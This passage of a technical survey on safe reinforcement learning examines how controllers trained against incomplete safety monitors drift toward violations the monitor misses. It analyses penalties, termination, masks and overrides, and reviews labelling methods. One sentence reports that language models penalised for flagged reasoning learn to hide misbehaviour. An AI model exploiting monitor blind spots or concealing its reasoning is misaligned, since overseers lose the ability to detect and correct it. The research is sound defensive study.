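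Using the coverage measured with C2 to predict C5's crash rate gives a far too optimistic result. Averaged over the four levels, C2 with the monitor crashes 0.154 times per kilometre. The predicted rate for C5 is 0.107, almost a third lower than C2's. This is 39% below C5's actual rate of 0.174, which is 13% higher than C2's.

The monitor helped every controller, and C5 with the monitor was still safer than C1 with the monitor at all four levels. The monitor could hardly have done harm, because the replay excluded braking at the wrong moment. On a real road, hard braking on a false alarm can cause a rear-end collision. The crash rates with the monitor were also calculated, by multiplying the rate without the monitor by one minus the coverage. Nobody observed the car driving on after a successful emergency stop and meeting its next hazard. The published rates have no error bars, and the 4%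 rise at h0 could well be noise, although the drop in coverage is large at every level.

The car that Terrosi and colleagues tested was immature and unrealistically unsafe throughout. This let them count many crashes, but they do not offer their numbers as estimates for any real vehicle. They claim to have shown that such "nasty surprises" can occur, so a safety argument cannot assume they won't, but they do not know whether the surprises are common or rare. The evidence comes from five checkpoints, one monitor and one simulator, and they call for repeated training runs to find out how often coverage rises and how often it falls.

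The existence claim is enough to change how one should measure. Terrosi and colleagues conclude that the controller and monitor need to be quantitatively assessed together after every change to the learned part. In a simulator this means repeating the paired runs, which takes computing time. Where hazards are expensive to stage, the formula for coverage suggests a partial shortcut, which is to measure c_k once for each kind of hazard and, after an update, re-estimate only how often the new controller creates each kind. In the illustration above, an engineer who knew that coverage was 90% for easy hazards and 30% for hard ones, and saw that C5's hazards were now half easy and half hard, could have calculated the correct coverage of 60% without staging any new hazards. The shortcut fails if the kinds are too coarse or if the controller finds a hazard that is not on the list, as a controller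 that explores sometimes will.

The experiment also leaves open a case closer to most safe reinforcement learning, in which training uses the monitor's alarms to make the controller safer. Terrosi and colleagues ask whether this would worsen the loss of coverage. It plausibly would, because alarms teach a controller to avoid only the hazards that the monitor detects, so the hazards that remain will increasingly be ones it misses.

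## Choosing what an alarm does to the learner: penalty, termination, mask or override

Alarms can push a controller towards the hazards that the monitor misses, and how strongly they do so depends on what an alarm does. An alarm can subtract from the reward, end the episode, remove the action from the controller's options, or replace the action with a safer one. Each choice gives the controller different data to learn from, so the effects of a missed violation differ too.

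### Penalty

A penalty lets the action go ahead and charges for it. Let m be 1 if the monitor raises an alarm on a step and 0 otherwise. The better-informed estimate in the Q-learning update then becomes

$$r - P\,m + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a').$$

With only a penalty, the learner still observes the action it chose, the reward and the state that followed. But nothing prevents violations during training, which is why Saunders and colleagues used a penalty-only learner as a baseline for human intervention. When the monitor misses a violation, m is 0 and the update is the same as for a safe step.

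Massiani and colleagues prove in *Safe Value Functions* that some finite penalty always makes the optimal policy safe. Any larger penalty works too, but it is often impossible to compute the smallest one that does. A crude upper estimate is easy to derive for a system without randomness. Suppose the task reward is between 0 and 1 per step, a violation ends the episode, and any action that leaves the viability kernel leads to a violation within T steps. Leaving the kernel can earn at most 1/(1 − γ) in reward, while staying inside earns at least 0. Leaving therefore never pays if

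$$P > \frac{1}{\gamma^{T}(1-\gamma)}.$$

With γ = 0.9 and an immediate violation, a penalty above 10 is enough. A delay raises this minimum because the learner discounts the penalty. In the pendulum example, the alarm sounded about a quarter of a second after the bar became unrecoverable. That is five steps if the controller acts every 0.05 seconds, so the penalty has to exceed 16.9. Most tasks need a smaller penalty, since few shortcuts earn the maximum reward at every step.

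All this assumes that every violation incurs the penalty. Suppose an unsafe shortcut earns G more than the best safe route, after subtracting anything the violation itself costs, and the monitor detects it with probability q. The shortcut's expected advantage is G − qP, so it is attractive when

$$G > qP.$$

Terrosi and colleagues measured a coverage of q = 0.76 for their second driving checkpoint in basic traffic. With that coverage and a penalty of P = 10, the average penalty for a violation is 7.6, so a shortcut that gains 9 is attractive, although it would not be with a perfect monitor. Raising P above 9/0.76, or about 11.8, makes the shortcut unattractive but also increases the loss from false alarms. If a harmless action sets off the alarm 5% of the time, it loses 0.5 on average with a penalty of 10. A penalty of 100 raises that loss to 5, which may be enough to make the controller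 avoid the action.

A larger penalty no longer helps if the misses are systematic. Suppose there are 100 unsafe routes, each worth 5 more than the best safe one before any penalty, and the monitor always catches 76 of them and never catches the other 24. With a penalty of P = 10, a caught route is worth 5 less than the best safe one, while an uncaught route is still worth 5 more. Raising P to 1,000 lowers the value of the caught routes further but doesn't change the value of the uncaught ones.

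Early in training, a controller that tries unsafe routes at random sets off the alarm on 76% of them. As it learns, it abandons the routes that set off the alarm and moves towards the unsafe ones that the monitor never catches. By the end, it may take an unsafe route in every episode without setting off the alarm. Experiments since 2025 show the same effect in language models, where penalising reasoning that a monitor flags can teach a model to misbehave without revealing it in that reasoning.

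### Termination

If an alarm ends the episode, there is no future return to estimate, and the better-informed estimate becomes

$$r - P\,m + \gamma\,(1-m)\max_{a'} Q(s',a').$$

Termination can deter the learner even with P = 0, because it forfeits all later rewards, but this only works if those rewards are positive. If every step gives a negative reward, the learner can do better by setting off the alarm as soon as possible. To avoid this, Hamilton, Dunlap and colleagues (2022) added 5 to the reward at every step of a pendulum task in *Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance*.

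If an alarm ends the episode, the learner gets no data from after the alarm, so it cannot learn how to recover from a flagged state. If the monitor misses a violation, the episode continues and the learner keeps collecting reward in the unsafe region. A crash that physically stops the robot still deters the learner because the reward stops even without an alarm, but a missed speeding violation doesn't.

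Random misses weaken termination less than they weaken a penalty. Let V be the return still to come on the safe route, and assume the alarm comes before the shortcut has earned anything. A detected attempt then yields −P and a missed one V + G. The shortcut is attractive when

$$-qP + (1-q)(V+G) > V, \quad\text{or}\quad G > \frac{q\,(V+P)}{1-q}.$$

With q = 0.76, V = 10 and no explicit penalty, the break-even is 31.7, about four times the figure for a penalty of 10.

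### Mask

A mask removes flagged actions before the controller chooses. If M(s) is the set of actions still permitted in state s, the controller chooses from M(s) and the better-informed estimate becomes

$$r + \gamma \max_{a' \in M(s')} Q(s',a').$$

The maximum in the value update must also exclude masked actions. Suppose the reward is 1, γ is 0.9 and the best permitted action in the next state is worth 6, so the correct estimate is 6.4. If a masked action still has an untested initial value of 8 and the maximum includes it, the estimate rises to 8.2. The learner can't correct this error through experience, because it never carries out the masked action.

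When the monitor misses a violation, the mask leaves the unsafe action available. If misses are random, the controller can take the action on some visits, and it learns about the action only from those visits. It receives the action's full benefit and no penalty, so it will take the action whenever the mask allows it. If the miss is systematic, the action is always available and nothing distinguishes it from a safe one.

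### Override

An override lets the controller propose any action a, but carries out a safer action b when the monitor raises an alarm. The reward and the next state then result from b. The designer has to decide which action to put in the learner's records. Hamilton and colleagues compare three options:

- Store the proposed action a with the reward that b earned.
- Store the same data, but subtract a penalty for the intervention.
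- Store b as if the controller had chosen it.

If the records contain the proposed action and the override carries no penalty, the learner comes to value the unsafe action as highly as the safe one that replaced it, and has no reason to stop proposing it. If the records contain only the replacement action, the learner has no data about the unsafe proposal.

Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection*, analyse overrides that replace an unsafe action with the closest safe one. These overrides cause what they call *action aliasing*, where different proposed actions become the same action and earn the same return. For example, if the largest safe push is 4 units, proposals of 5 and 12 both become 4. If the learner improves its policy by following the slope of the estimated return, that slope is zero above 4, so it doesn't show that 5 is much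 closer to safe than 12.

A penalty proportional to the squared size of the correction restores the slope. With a weight of 0.5, the penalty is 0.5 for the proposal of 5 and 32 for the proposal of 12. If the monitor misses an unsafe proposal, however, the override leaves it unchanged, so the correction and the penalty are both zero. The return varies normally with the action there, so if it rises towards the missed actions, the learner will move towards them.

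The designer can treat the override as part of the environment, so that the learner has to infer its effect from data, or build the override into the policy and differentiate through it. Markgraf and colleagues prove that both versions have the same optimal value function. The two versions also produce identical updates in A2C, whose policy assigns probabilities to actions, but their updates can differ in TD3, whose policy picks a single action. Without a fix for aliasing, the environment version of TD3 did clearly better at balancing a quadrotor, navigating around obstacles and managing a building's energy use, while the policy version did slightly better on a pendulum.

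With suitable fixes, one of the policy versions always matched or beat the penalised environment version, but the policy versions took 3 to 12 times as long to compute. Each result covers seven training runs. The main comparison uses the best of four penalty weights for each method, so a designer who cannot try several weights may see smaller gains. On the pendulum, large weights made the environment version considerably worse. The choice of version affects learning and computing time, but neither version can correct an action that the monitor misses.

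Masks and overrides also need earlier alarms than penalties do. By the time the angle-only pendulum monitor raises an alarm, no replacement action can save the bar from falling. A late penalty can still lower the value of the push that caused the fall, because the Bellman update carries the penalty back to earlier actions. A monitor that detects every fall, but always too late to prevent it, might therefore be adequate for a penalty but useless for an override.

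The table compares how large a shortcut's benefit must be before the shortcut becomes attractive. The entries hold if misses are random and, except in the penalty row, the alarm comes in time to block the shortcut. K is the return the controller loses when an override sends it on a less efficient route.

| Response to an alarm | Shortcut attractive when | Break-even at q = 0.76 |
|---|---|---|
| Penalty P, action goes ahead | G > qP | 7.6 with P = 10 |
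| Termination | G > q(V + P)/(1 − q) | 31.7 with V = 10, P = 0 |
| Mask | G > 0 | 0 |
| Override, proposed action stored | G > qK/(1 − q) | 6.3 with K = 2 |
| Override plus penalty | G > q(K + P)/(1 − q) | 38 with K = 2, P = 10 |

A low break-even does not necessarily mean more violations, because a mask or override stops 76% of attempts at the shortcut, whereas a penalty alone lets every attempt go ahead. If the monitor never detects the shortcut, q is 0 and every break-even in the table falls to 0, so no response can deter the controller.

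### Training with an override and then removing it

Hamilton and colleagues trained 880 agents, with ten random seeds for each of 88 set-ups, to find out how an override affects learning. In trying to replicate earlier studies, they had found unfair comparisons, such as giving the safe method easier starting positions or tuning only its settings. Once they corrected for these, almost all the claimed improvements disappeared.

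The experiments used a pendulum and two versions of a spacecraft docking task. In the docking task, a craft starts at rest 100 to 150 metres from another and has to come within 20 metres at less than 0.2 metres per second, while obeying a speed limit that falls as it approaches, from about 0.4 metres per second at 100 metres. Each trained agent then went through 100 evaluations with the override active and 100 without it.

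The results below are for the two-dimensional docking task and PPO, an algorithm that learns from the current policy's actions. The override switched to a backup controller when the craft was about to leave a predefined safe set.

| Training method | Docked, override on | Docked, override off | Steps in violation per episode, override off |
|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty or override | 60% | 47% | 132 |
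| Penalty for violations | 67% | 68% | 1.1 |
| Override, proposed action stored | 85% | 83% | 155 |
| Override plus penalty | 88% | 89% | 1.2 |
| Override, executed action stored | 0% | 0% | 18 |

Agents trained with the override but no penalty docked well, but they broke the speed limit for much of the journey once their actions were no longer corrected. Their episodes averaged 230 steps, of which 155 were violations. Adding a penalty for each intervention reduced the average to about one violation per episode. The penalty was 0.001 per intervention, compared with a reward of 1 for docking, but the penalised agents also lost at least 0.1 for each step above a maximum speed.

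Storing the executed action failed completely here. Hamilton and colleagues suggest that the override kept the agents from exploring alternatives near the boundary. Another likely reason is that PPO's update treats the recorded action as the policy's choice even when the backup controller chose it. On the pendulum, PPO agents trained this way lasted all 200 steps with the override but only 65 on average without it. Agents trained with SAC, which can learn from actions the current policy did not choose, lasted all 200 steps with or without the override.

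The type of override also mattered. One type simulated the backup controller's future path instead of using a predefined safe set. PPO agents trained with this override and no penalty docked 92% of the time with it and 34% without it. For agents trained with a penalty, the rate fell from 73% to 46% when the override was removed. In the three-dimensional version, the penalised agents did not become dependent on the override (89% with it and 92% without). Hamilton and colleagues conclude that any training with an override risks dependence, and that the random seed partly determines whether an agent becomes dependent. A penalty makes dependence less likely but does not rule it out.

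The results for overrides were less favourable with SAC. Almost none of the SAC agents learned to dock in the two-dimensional task, probably because the reward had been designed for PPO. When tested without the override, agents trained with a penalty alone averaged 18 steps in violation per episode, and those trained with an override and a penalty averaged 59. Across all the experiments, the penalty alone was the most consistent method. Hamilton and colleagues recommend an override plus a penalty when violations during training are unacceptable.

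These experiments don't directly measure the effect of an incomplete monitor, because their overrides were designed to miss nothing. But switching an override off has the same effect as a monitor that misses every violation, and the results show how badly a controller that has relied on being corrected can then behave. An agent that has learned from penalties to keep its speed down may still do so when the monitor occasionally misses a violation. This is less plausible in a region where the monitor has never raised an alarm and the reward favours speed.

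### Override for the robot, termination for the learner

An alarm can affect the robot and the learner's records differently. *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Advantage-Based Intervention* (Wagener, Boots and Cheng, 2021) proposes an algorithm, SAILR, in which a backup policy takes over the robot after an alarm and keeps it safe if the backup works. In the learner's records, the flagged action ends the episode with a reward of −1. An ordinary reinforcement-learning algorithm can then train on these records without a separate constraint.

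The monitor uses an estimate Q̄(s,a) of the discounted probability of a violation if the controller takes action a and the backup policy μ acts from then on. It intervenes when

$$\bar Q(s,a) - \bar Q(s,\mu) > \eta,$$

that is, when the proposed action is more dangerous than the backup by more than a threshold η. The comparison prevents pointless interventions. In a state where the backup would fail anyway, a rule based on Q̄(s,a) alone would override every action, whereas this one lets the controller explore.

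Task rewards are never negative in this set-up, so any negative terminal reward keeps the optimal policy away from flagged actions, provided that every state with a flagged action also has an unflagged one. The unflagged action earns at least 0 from then on, which is better than −1. If some states have only flagged actions, the controller has to avoid reaching those states, and the rewards it collects on the way there can outweigh any given finite penalty.

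An experiment with a simulated running robot, the half-cheetah, suggests that this condition matters in practice. The robot earned reward for speed and had to keep one of its links within a height range. With a simple monitor that predicted the link's height after the next action, the robot had no violations during training, but the trained controller was consistently unsafe without the monitor. Wagener and colleagues think this was probably because some states had no unflagged action. Controllers trained with monitors that used a model to plan several steps ahead remained safe on their own. All three versions of SAILR had orders of magnitude fewer violations during training than the constrained learning methods they were compared with.

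SAILR's safety guarantee includes a term for an estimator that understates danger. Let σ be the largest amount by which Q̄ falls short of the risk implied by the next state, over all safe states and actions. If training finds a policy within ε of the best return on the modified records, its discounted violation probability without the monitor is at most

$$\bar Q(d_0,\mu) + \frac{\min\{\sigma+\eta,\,2\gamma\}}{1-\gamma} + \varepsilon,$$

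where the leading term is the estimated risk of the backup policy from the starting states. With γ = 0.99 and η = 0, a σ of 0.001 adds 0.1 to the bound. A σ of 0.01 adds 1, which makes the bound useless, since no probability exceeds 1.

If the estimator systematically assigns zero risk to even one action that leads straight to a violation, σ is at least γ, however accurate the estimator is elsewhere. The actual risk may still be small if the controller rarely reaches the state where that action is available. But the −1 applies only to flagged actions, so the optimal policy on the modified records can include any unsafe action that the monitor misses.

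### Does a filter cost performance?

Oh, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) prove in *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning Under Safety Filtering* that an override need not limit how good a controller can become. They treat the filter as part of the environment. The controller proposes an action, the filter may replace it, and the learner sees only the resulting reward and state. If the controller comes within ε of the best return in this filtered environment, the controller and filter together come within ε of the best return that any safe policy could achieve. An algorithm that normally converges will also converge in the filtered environment.

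The result concerns the return training eventually reaches, so training could still be slower. It also requires the filter to stay active after training, whereas Hamilton and colleagues ran tests without the override. In experiments on Safety Gymnasium, a standard set of simulated tasks, Oh and colleagues report no violations during training and final performance at least as good as without a filter.

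The proof assumes a *perfect filter*, which must keep the system in the viability kernel and leave every safe action unchanged everywhere in that kernel. A false alarm changes a safe action, which can reduce performance. A miss lets an unsafe action through, which breaks the condition that Oh and colleagues need for safety. Methods for building filters from models differ in how closely they can approach this ideal.

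With an incomplete filter, the algorithm may still converge, since a fixed filter with gaps also defines a fixed environment. But the best policy in that environment can include violations that the filter misses. If the best safe route earns 20 and an undetected shortcut adds 5, training converges towards 25, more than any safe policy can earn. High final performance is therefore less reassuring than it would be with a perfect filter, because it could equally come from a controller that has learned to exploit the misses.

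## Finding labels for the states the monitor missed

A safety estimator trained only on the monitor's verdicts learns to predict those verdicts, including the misses. To correct the monitor, it needs other evidence that an unflagged state was unsafe. That evidence can come from failures, later alarms, or people who judge recorded runs or demonstrate the task.

### Tracing failures and alarms back

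If the pendulum falls, the controller must have passed through an unrecoverable state beforehand, but the fall doesn't show when. A simple rule labels the last k steps before each fall as unsafe, but no single k fits every fall. Suppose the bar is at 5 degrees and moving outward at 0.6 rad/s, and the controller acts every 0.05 seconds and pushes inward at full force. By the small-angle equation, the bar tilts to half a radian in about 0.7 seconds, or 14 steps. At 0.46 rad/s, it is only just unrecoverable and takes 1.3 seconds, or 26 steps. With k = 14, the rule leaves 12 unrecoverable steps of the slower fall unlabelled. With k = 26, it also labels the 12 steps before the faster bar reached 5 degrees, when the controller may still have been able to save it.

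Each of these labels requires a failure. In a simulator, a failure only uses computing time, but on a physical robot it is what the monitor was meant to prevent. Labels from failures also don't cover unsafe behaviour that has no visible consequence, such as speeding on an empty road.

Engineers can label some missed states with no extra effort by working back from a later alarm. The angle-only monitor judges the bar safe at 5 degrees but raises its alarm about a quarter of a second later, so engineers can relabel the five steps in between as unsafe. This may mislabel some safe states, since the controller could have made the fatal push during those steps. The method also can't label missed states that never lead to an alarm.

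### Silence is a missing label

Most silent steps lead to neither a failure nor an alarm, but labeling them all safe mislabels the violations that the monitor missed. Suppose the controller visits a region 100 times and the monitor raises 30 alarms, all correct. If the monitor detects only 75% of unsafe visits, the 30 alarms imply 40 unsafe visits, so 10 of the 70 silent visits were unsafe. An estimator that treats silence as safe would learn an unsafe rate of 30% instead of 40%.

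Biologists have the same problem with specialised databases, which list proteins known to have some function but contain no list of proteins that lack it. Elkan and Noto (2008), in *Learning Classifiers from Only Positive and Unlabeled Data*, treat the unlisted proteins as unlabelled, and the same can be done with silent steps. Let x be what the estimator observes and c the probability that the monitor flags an unsafe step. If there are no false alarms and c is the same for every x, then

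$$P(\text{alarm}\mid x) = c\,P(\text{unsafe}\mid x), \quad\text{so}\quad P(\text{unsafe}\mid x) = \frac{P(\text{alarm}\mid x)}{c}.$$

The designer can therefore train an ordinary classifier to predict alarms and divide its output by c. In the example, 0.30/0.75 gives the correct 40%. Alternatively, each silent step can enter the training data twice, once as unsafe with weight

$$w(x) = \frac{1-c}{c}\cdot\frac{P(\text{alarm}\mid x)}{1-P(\text{alarm}\mid x)}$$

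and once as safe with weight 1 − w(x). Here w is 0.14, which matches the 10 unsafe visits among 70 silent ones.

Dividing by the constant c doesn't change the order of the estimates, so a controller that only picks the least dangerous action doesn't need to know c. An action mask with a threshold does, because c determines where to set the threshold on the predicted alarm probability. If c is 0.75, a mask that blocks actions at least 50% likely to be unsafe has to block those with a predicted alarm probability of 37.5% or more.

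Staged hazards are one way to measure c. Elkan and Noto instead estimate it by averaging the classifier's predictions over flagged examples that it did not train on. In a synthetic test where the true value was 0.2, this gave 0.193 from 20 labelled examples. The method assumes that flagged situations are almost certainly unsafe given x, but this isn't true in the region above. If every alarm came from regions like it, the average prediction, and so the estimate of c, would be 0.30. Dividing the region's prediction of 0.30 by that estimate gives 1, which would imply that every visit there is unsafe.

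False alarms need a further correction. If the monitor flags a safe step with probability f, the estimate becomes

$$P(\text{unsafe}\mid x) = \frac{P(\text{alarm}\mid x)-f}{c-f},$$

or 36% in the example with f = 5%. Testing the estimator is also awkward, because one that correctly flags a missed state looks wrong when alarms serve as the test labels. *Recovering True Classifier Performance in Positive-Unlabeled Learning* derives corrections for such test scores, including for data in which some of the positive labels are false.

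None of this helps with systematic misses. Suppose four regions get equally many visits, and 40% of the visits to each are unsafe. The monitor detects every unsafe visit in three of the regions and none in the fourth, so c is again 0.75 on average. Dividing by 0.75 raises the estimate in the first three regions from 40%, which was correct, to 53%, and leaves the estimate in the fourth at zero.

Using a separate detection rate c(x) for each situation would correct the estimates in the three regions. *Learning from biased positive-unlabeled data via threshold calibration* notes that existing methods for biased labels must either estimate such rates or make restrictive assumptions about how the labels arise. But in the fourth region, c(x) is zero and the formula becomes 0/0. The alarm data there are compatible with any level of danger, so the labels have to come from a source other than the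 monitor.

### Judging a segment instead of a step

A person reviewing recordings can supply labels without relying on the monitor, but judging every step takes too long. Chirra, Varakantham and Paruchuri (2024), in *Safety through feedback in Constrained RL*, divide each recorded run into segments and ask an evaluator for one label per segment. A segment is labelled unsafe if any step in it is unsafe. The learner then has to work out which steps were responsible for the label, a problem called *credit assignment*.

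The direct approach is to estimate each step's probability of being safe and multiply these to get the segment's probability. Over long segments the product collapses. If the model gives each of 200 steps a 95% chance of being safe, the product is about 1 in 30,000, and training becomes unstable. Chirra and colleagues' method, RLSF, instead copies the segment's label to each of its steps and trains an ordinary classifier on the result. With enough data, the best estimate is

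$$\hat p = \frac{n_{\text{safe}}}{n_{\text{safe}}+n_{\text{unsafe}}},$$

where the two n's measure how often the step's state and action appear in safe and in unsafe segments. An unsafe step appears only in unsafe segments, so its estimate is zero. A safe step appears in both kinds, and the method calls it unsafe if its estimate is below one half. For example, a safe step that appears 80 times, 50 of them in unsafe segments, has an estimate of 0.375 and becomes a false alarm.

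RLSF thus errs by overstating cost, whereas an incomplete monitor understates it. Chirra and colleagues prove that the inferred cost is never lower than the true cost, so a controller that keeps the inferred cost within the limit also keeps the true cost within it. The proof assumes that the evaluator's labels are correct and that the feedback covers every state and action. Occasional mistakes by the evaluator should do little harm. Suppose a state is the only unsafe one in each segment where it appears. If the evaluator overlooks it in 30% of those segments, most of them are still marked unsafe. If the evaluator overlooks it in 60%, as might happen when the evaluator can't see velocities, the classifier learns to label the state safe.

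To save labels, RLSF requests feedback only on runs that contain enough states that feedback has not yet covered. It identifies states by a hash that depends on their direction as vectors and ignores their size. On the pendulum, this would give a recoverable bar at 5 degrees and 0.3 rad/s the same hash as an unrecoverable one at 10 degrees and 0.6 rad/s. Such collisions presumably matter less with dozens of state variables, but the approach still assumes that states with similar hashes are similarly dangerous.

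In several tasks, Chirra and colleagues report performance close to that of a learner that knows the true cost, using only labels on whole runs. They also reused the learned cost to train a robot with a different body without new feedback. However, according to their slides on *Safety through feedback in Constrained RL*, the more complex tasks, including driving and pushing objects, needed a label for every state. All the feedback was synthetic, and they expect real feedback to be noisier.

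### Assigning blame within a whole run

RLSF has to know how much cost the controller may incur. TraCeS, Low and Kumar's method, learns this as well, from nothing more than labels saying whether a run, or part of one, was acceptable. After every step, its model estimates the probability that the run so far is safe. The step's score is the ratio of the new estimate to the previous one:

$$\hat P^{\Delta}_t = \frac{\hat P(\text{safe up to } t)}{\hat P(\text{safe up to } t-1)}.$$

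If the estimate falls from 0.98 to 0.95 and then to 0.19, the last step scores 0.19/0.95 = 0.2 and accounts for most of the drop. Multiplying the scores of all the steps gives the estimate for the whole run, which the model learns to match to the label. No score can exceed 1, so good behaviour after a violation can't raise the estimate.

The controller then maximises reward subject to

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t \log \hat P^{\Delta}_t\Big] \ge \log d,$$

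with d = 0.9. Without the discount factor, this would guarantee that at least 90% of runs are safe according to the model. Discounting weakens the constraint, since with γ = 0.99 a bad step 100 steps into the run counts for only 37% as much as one at the start.

Low and Kumar tested TraCeS on 12 simulated tasks in which a run was acceptable if its total cost was at most 25. They hid this limit from the model. The table gives the average true cost of the trained controllers on eight tasks, over eight training runs each. "Known constraint" is a standard algorithm that observes the true cost and knows the limit.

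| Task | Cost, TraCeS | Cost, RLSF | Cost, known constraint | Labelled runs, TraCeS | Labelled runs, RLSF |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointCircle1 | 16.2 | 1.6 | 21.5 | 5,830 | 3,244 |
| PointCircle2 | 19.8 | 2.6 | 29.1 | 5,465 | 3,422 |
| CarCircle1 | 11.3 | 33.8 | 23.5 | 4,005 | 7,479 |
| CarCircle2 | 11.9 | 20.2 | 28.3 | 4,341 | 7,601 |
| Ant | 19.5 | 5.8 | 14.4 | 4,657 | 9,036 |
| HalfCheetah | 22.4 | 0.5 | 2.1 | 2,749 | 4,349 |
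| Hopper | 17.1 | 20.4 | 29.1 | 2,993 | 6,690 |
| Walker2d | 24.1 | 0.3 | 10.3 | 5,735 | 15,227 |

TraCeS kept its average cost below the limit of 25 in all 12 tasks. In the eight tasks shown, it earned more reward than RLSF in six and needed fewer labels in six, although RLSF was given the limit. Collecting its labels by hand would still take a person between 46 and 97 hours per task, at a minute per run. Low and Kumar got the labels from a script that had access to the true cost, and they first trained the model on an existing dataset until it was about 95% accurate.

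The cost TraCeS inferred usually peaked within five steps of the total cost passing the allowance of 25, with smaller spikes after other unsafe steps. TraCeS is therefore best at locating the step that used up the allowance. It may assign the same unsafe state a low cost early in a run and a much higher one later, so someone repairing a monitor can't rely on these costs to label individual states unless the allowance is close to zero.

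### Learning the numbers in a constraint

A designer who knows the form of a constraint but not its numbers can use far fewer labels. Yifru and Baheri (2024), in *Concurrent Learning of Policy and Unknown Safety Constraints in Reinforcement Learning*, start with a template such as "the speed never exceeds u" and ten safe and ten unsafe runs. They choose the value of u that best separates the two groups, train a controller under the resulting constraint, collect 50 runs from it and have an evaluator label each one. They then use the new labels to refine u, and repeat the cycle until the evaluator accepts enough of the controller's runs, 90% in two tasks and 75% in the third. Because the labelled runs come from the latest controller, they tend to show violations that the constraint used to train it missed.

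This took an average of 6 rounds for a running robot's speed limit, 9 for the two boundaries of a circular track and 17 for the positions of eight hazards. That comes to between 300 and 850 new labels. As in the RLSF and TraCeS experiments, a program with access to the true constraint replaced the human evaluator.

The learned limits were close to the true ones, but some were too loose. The learned speed limit was 3.35 instead of 3.21, so the constraint consistently misses violations at speeds between the two. It still classified every labelled run correctly, presumably because none of them had a top speed in that range. On the track, the learned boundaries were −0.93 and 1.064 instead of −1.20 and 1.0, so the first was too strict and the second too loose.

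With eight hazards, the errors were larger. The procedure placed one hazard's centre about 0.6 units from its true position. Since each hazard has a radius of 0.4, the learned constraint left most of that hazard uncovered. Controllers trained this way averaged 24.3 violations per episode, compared with 4.9 when the true positions were known and 48.8 without any constraint. They also earned more reward than with the true positions (16.5 against 11.5), which may mean they were cutting through the uncovered areas. These averages come from only three training runs.

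The template can miss unsafe states because it considers only the variables written into it. For example, if it limits only the pendulum's angle, it will ignore velocity no matter what the limit is. Yifru and Baheri acknowledge that the method needs a template and starting data, and does not guarantee a safe controller.

### Learning from demonstrations

An expert can demonstrate safe behaviour without describing it or causing any failures. Like alarms, demonstrations label only one class of states, safe or unsafe. A demonstrated state is presumably safe, but the expert may have avoided other states because they were dangerous or just because they were out of the way.

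Papadopoulos and Vouros (2026), in *Learning to Maintain Safety Through Expert Demonstrations in Settings with Unknown Constraints*, treat unfamiliar states with caution without ruling them out. Their algorithm, SafeQIL, trains a classifier φ(s) to estimate the probability that a state belongs to the demonstrations, and then mixes the task reward r_d with a penalty:

$$R = \varphi(s)\,r_d(s,a) + (1-\varphi(s))\log\varphi(s).$$

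With a task reward of 1, a state with φ = 0.9 gives about 0.89 and one with φ = 0.1 gives −1.97. SafeQIL also discourages value estimates for unfamiliar states that exceed the estimate for a similar demonstrated state. This is meant to stop a high task reward from leading the controller into states the expert never visited, while still rewarding actions that lead back to familiar ones.

Papadopoulos and Vouros recorded 40 violation-free human demonstrations for each of four simulated tasks. The table compares SafeQIL with the demonstrators and with SAC, the algorithm SafeQIL builds on, which has no safety component. The figures for the two algorithms are averages over three training runs.

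| Task | Cost, SafeQIL | Cost, SAC | Reward, SafeQIL | Reward, SAC | Reward, human |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reach goals among hazards | 34.2 | 49.2 | 5.3 | 27.5 | 11.4 |
| Circle within boundaries | 29.3 | 392.2 | 27.1 | 58.8 | 24.3 |
| Press buttons | 70.1 | 299.3 | −3.8 | 19.5 | 14.1 |
| Push an object | 57.2 | 245.4 | −0.6 | 1.5 | 7.5 |

SafeQIL reduced the cost in every task, but the cost stayed far above the demonstrations' zero. In three of the four tasks it also earned less reward than the people it learned from. A competing method that infers an explicit constraint had a lower cost in three tasks, but its reward collapsed in two of them. It's unclear how much SafeQIL's limit on value estimates contributes. Without the limit, the average cost in the goal task was slightly lower (29.0 against 34.2) but varied much more between training runs.

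Papadopoulos and Vouros list the coverage and quality of the demonstrations among the method's limitations. A careful expert rarely goes near the boundary of the safe region, so the demonstrations may contain very little data from the states where the monitor most needs correcting.

### Where the labels have to be right

With labels this expensive, it helps that some errors in a constraint are harmless. Massiani, Heim and Trimpe (2021), in *On exploration requirements for learning safety constraints*, consider a filter that replaces a controller's preferred action π(s) with the nearest action the constraint permits. In each state of the viability kernel, let a* be the nearest action that keeps the system inside it. The *critical set* contains every unsafe action a, meaning one that makes failure unavoidable, for which

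$$\|a-\pi(s)\|^2 \le \|a^*-\pi(s)\|^2.$$

They prove that, if a learned constraint permits a*, the filter chooses exactly as it would with the full set of safe actions if and only if the constraint excludes the whole critical set. The constraint can be wrong about any other action, either permitting an unsafe one or excluding a safe one.

Suppose pushes up to 0.5 are safe in some state and the controller proposes 0.6. The nearest safe push is 0.1 away, so the critical set contains the unsafe pushes up to 0.7. A constraint that wrongly permits 0.8 does no harm, because 0.5 is closer to 0.6 and the filter will still choose it. But if the constraint wrongly permits 0.65, the filter can choose that unsafe push, because it is closer to 0.6 than 0.5 is.

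Massiani and colleagues also show that the learner doesn't need to search for the critical set. If it follows the filtered controller, it keeps trying actions in that set until the constraint excludes them, though it may discover some of them by failing. In a simulation of a toy spaceship with one state variable and a fixed preferred controller, the learner failed four times in 20 episodes. Its constraint excluded 43% of the safe state-action pairs, but the resulting actions differed from the best safe ones by only 2% of the action range on average.

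The critical set stays small only if the controller consistently favours the same actions. When Massiani and colleagues replaced the fixed controller with one that proposed random actions, the critical set grew to include every unsafe action available from a recoverable state. A learning controller starts out closer to random, and its critical set changes as it comes to favour different actions. If the controller in the example comes to favour a push of 0.7, the critical set extends to 0.9, and the wrong label at 0.8, which had been harmless, lets an unsafe action through.

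## Training a safety estimator from alarms and human interventions

Ro and colleagues train their safety estimator on the monitor's own alarms, which are the easiest labels to collect. The estimator therefore has to learn that some states are unsafe even though the monitor labels them safe. An older approach has a person watch the controller and block dangerous actions, then trains a classifier to take over.

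### Two learners on a pendulum

Ro and colleagues run two learners side by side. The controller learns to balance the bar, while the safety estimator learns from the monitor to recognise unsafe states, including the hidden ones. The estimator then produces an action mask for the controller. Ro and colleagues also modify the Bellman equation from which the controller learns, but the text of their slides from SafeAI 2022, a workshop on AI safety, doesn't include the new equation, so it is unclear how the mask affects the value estimates.

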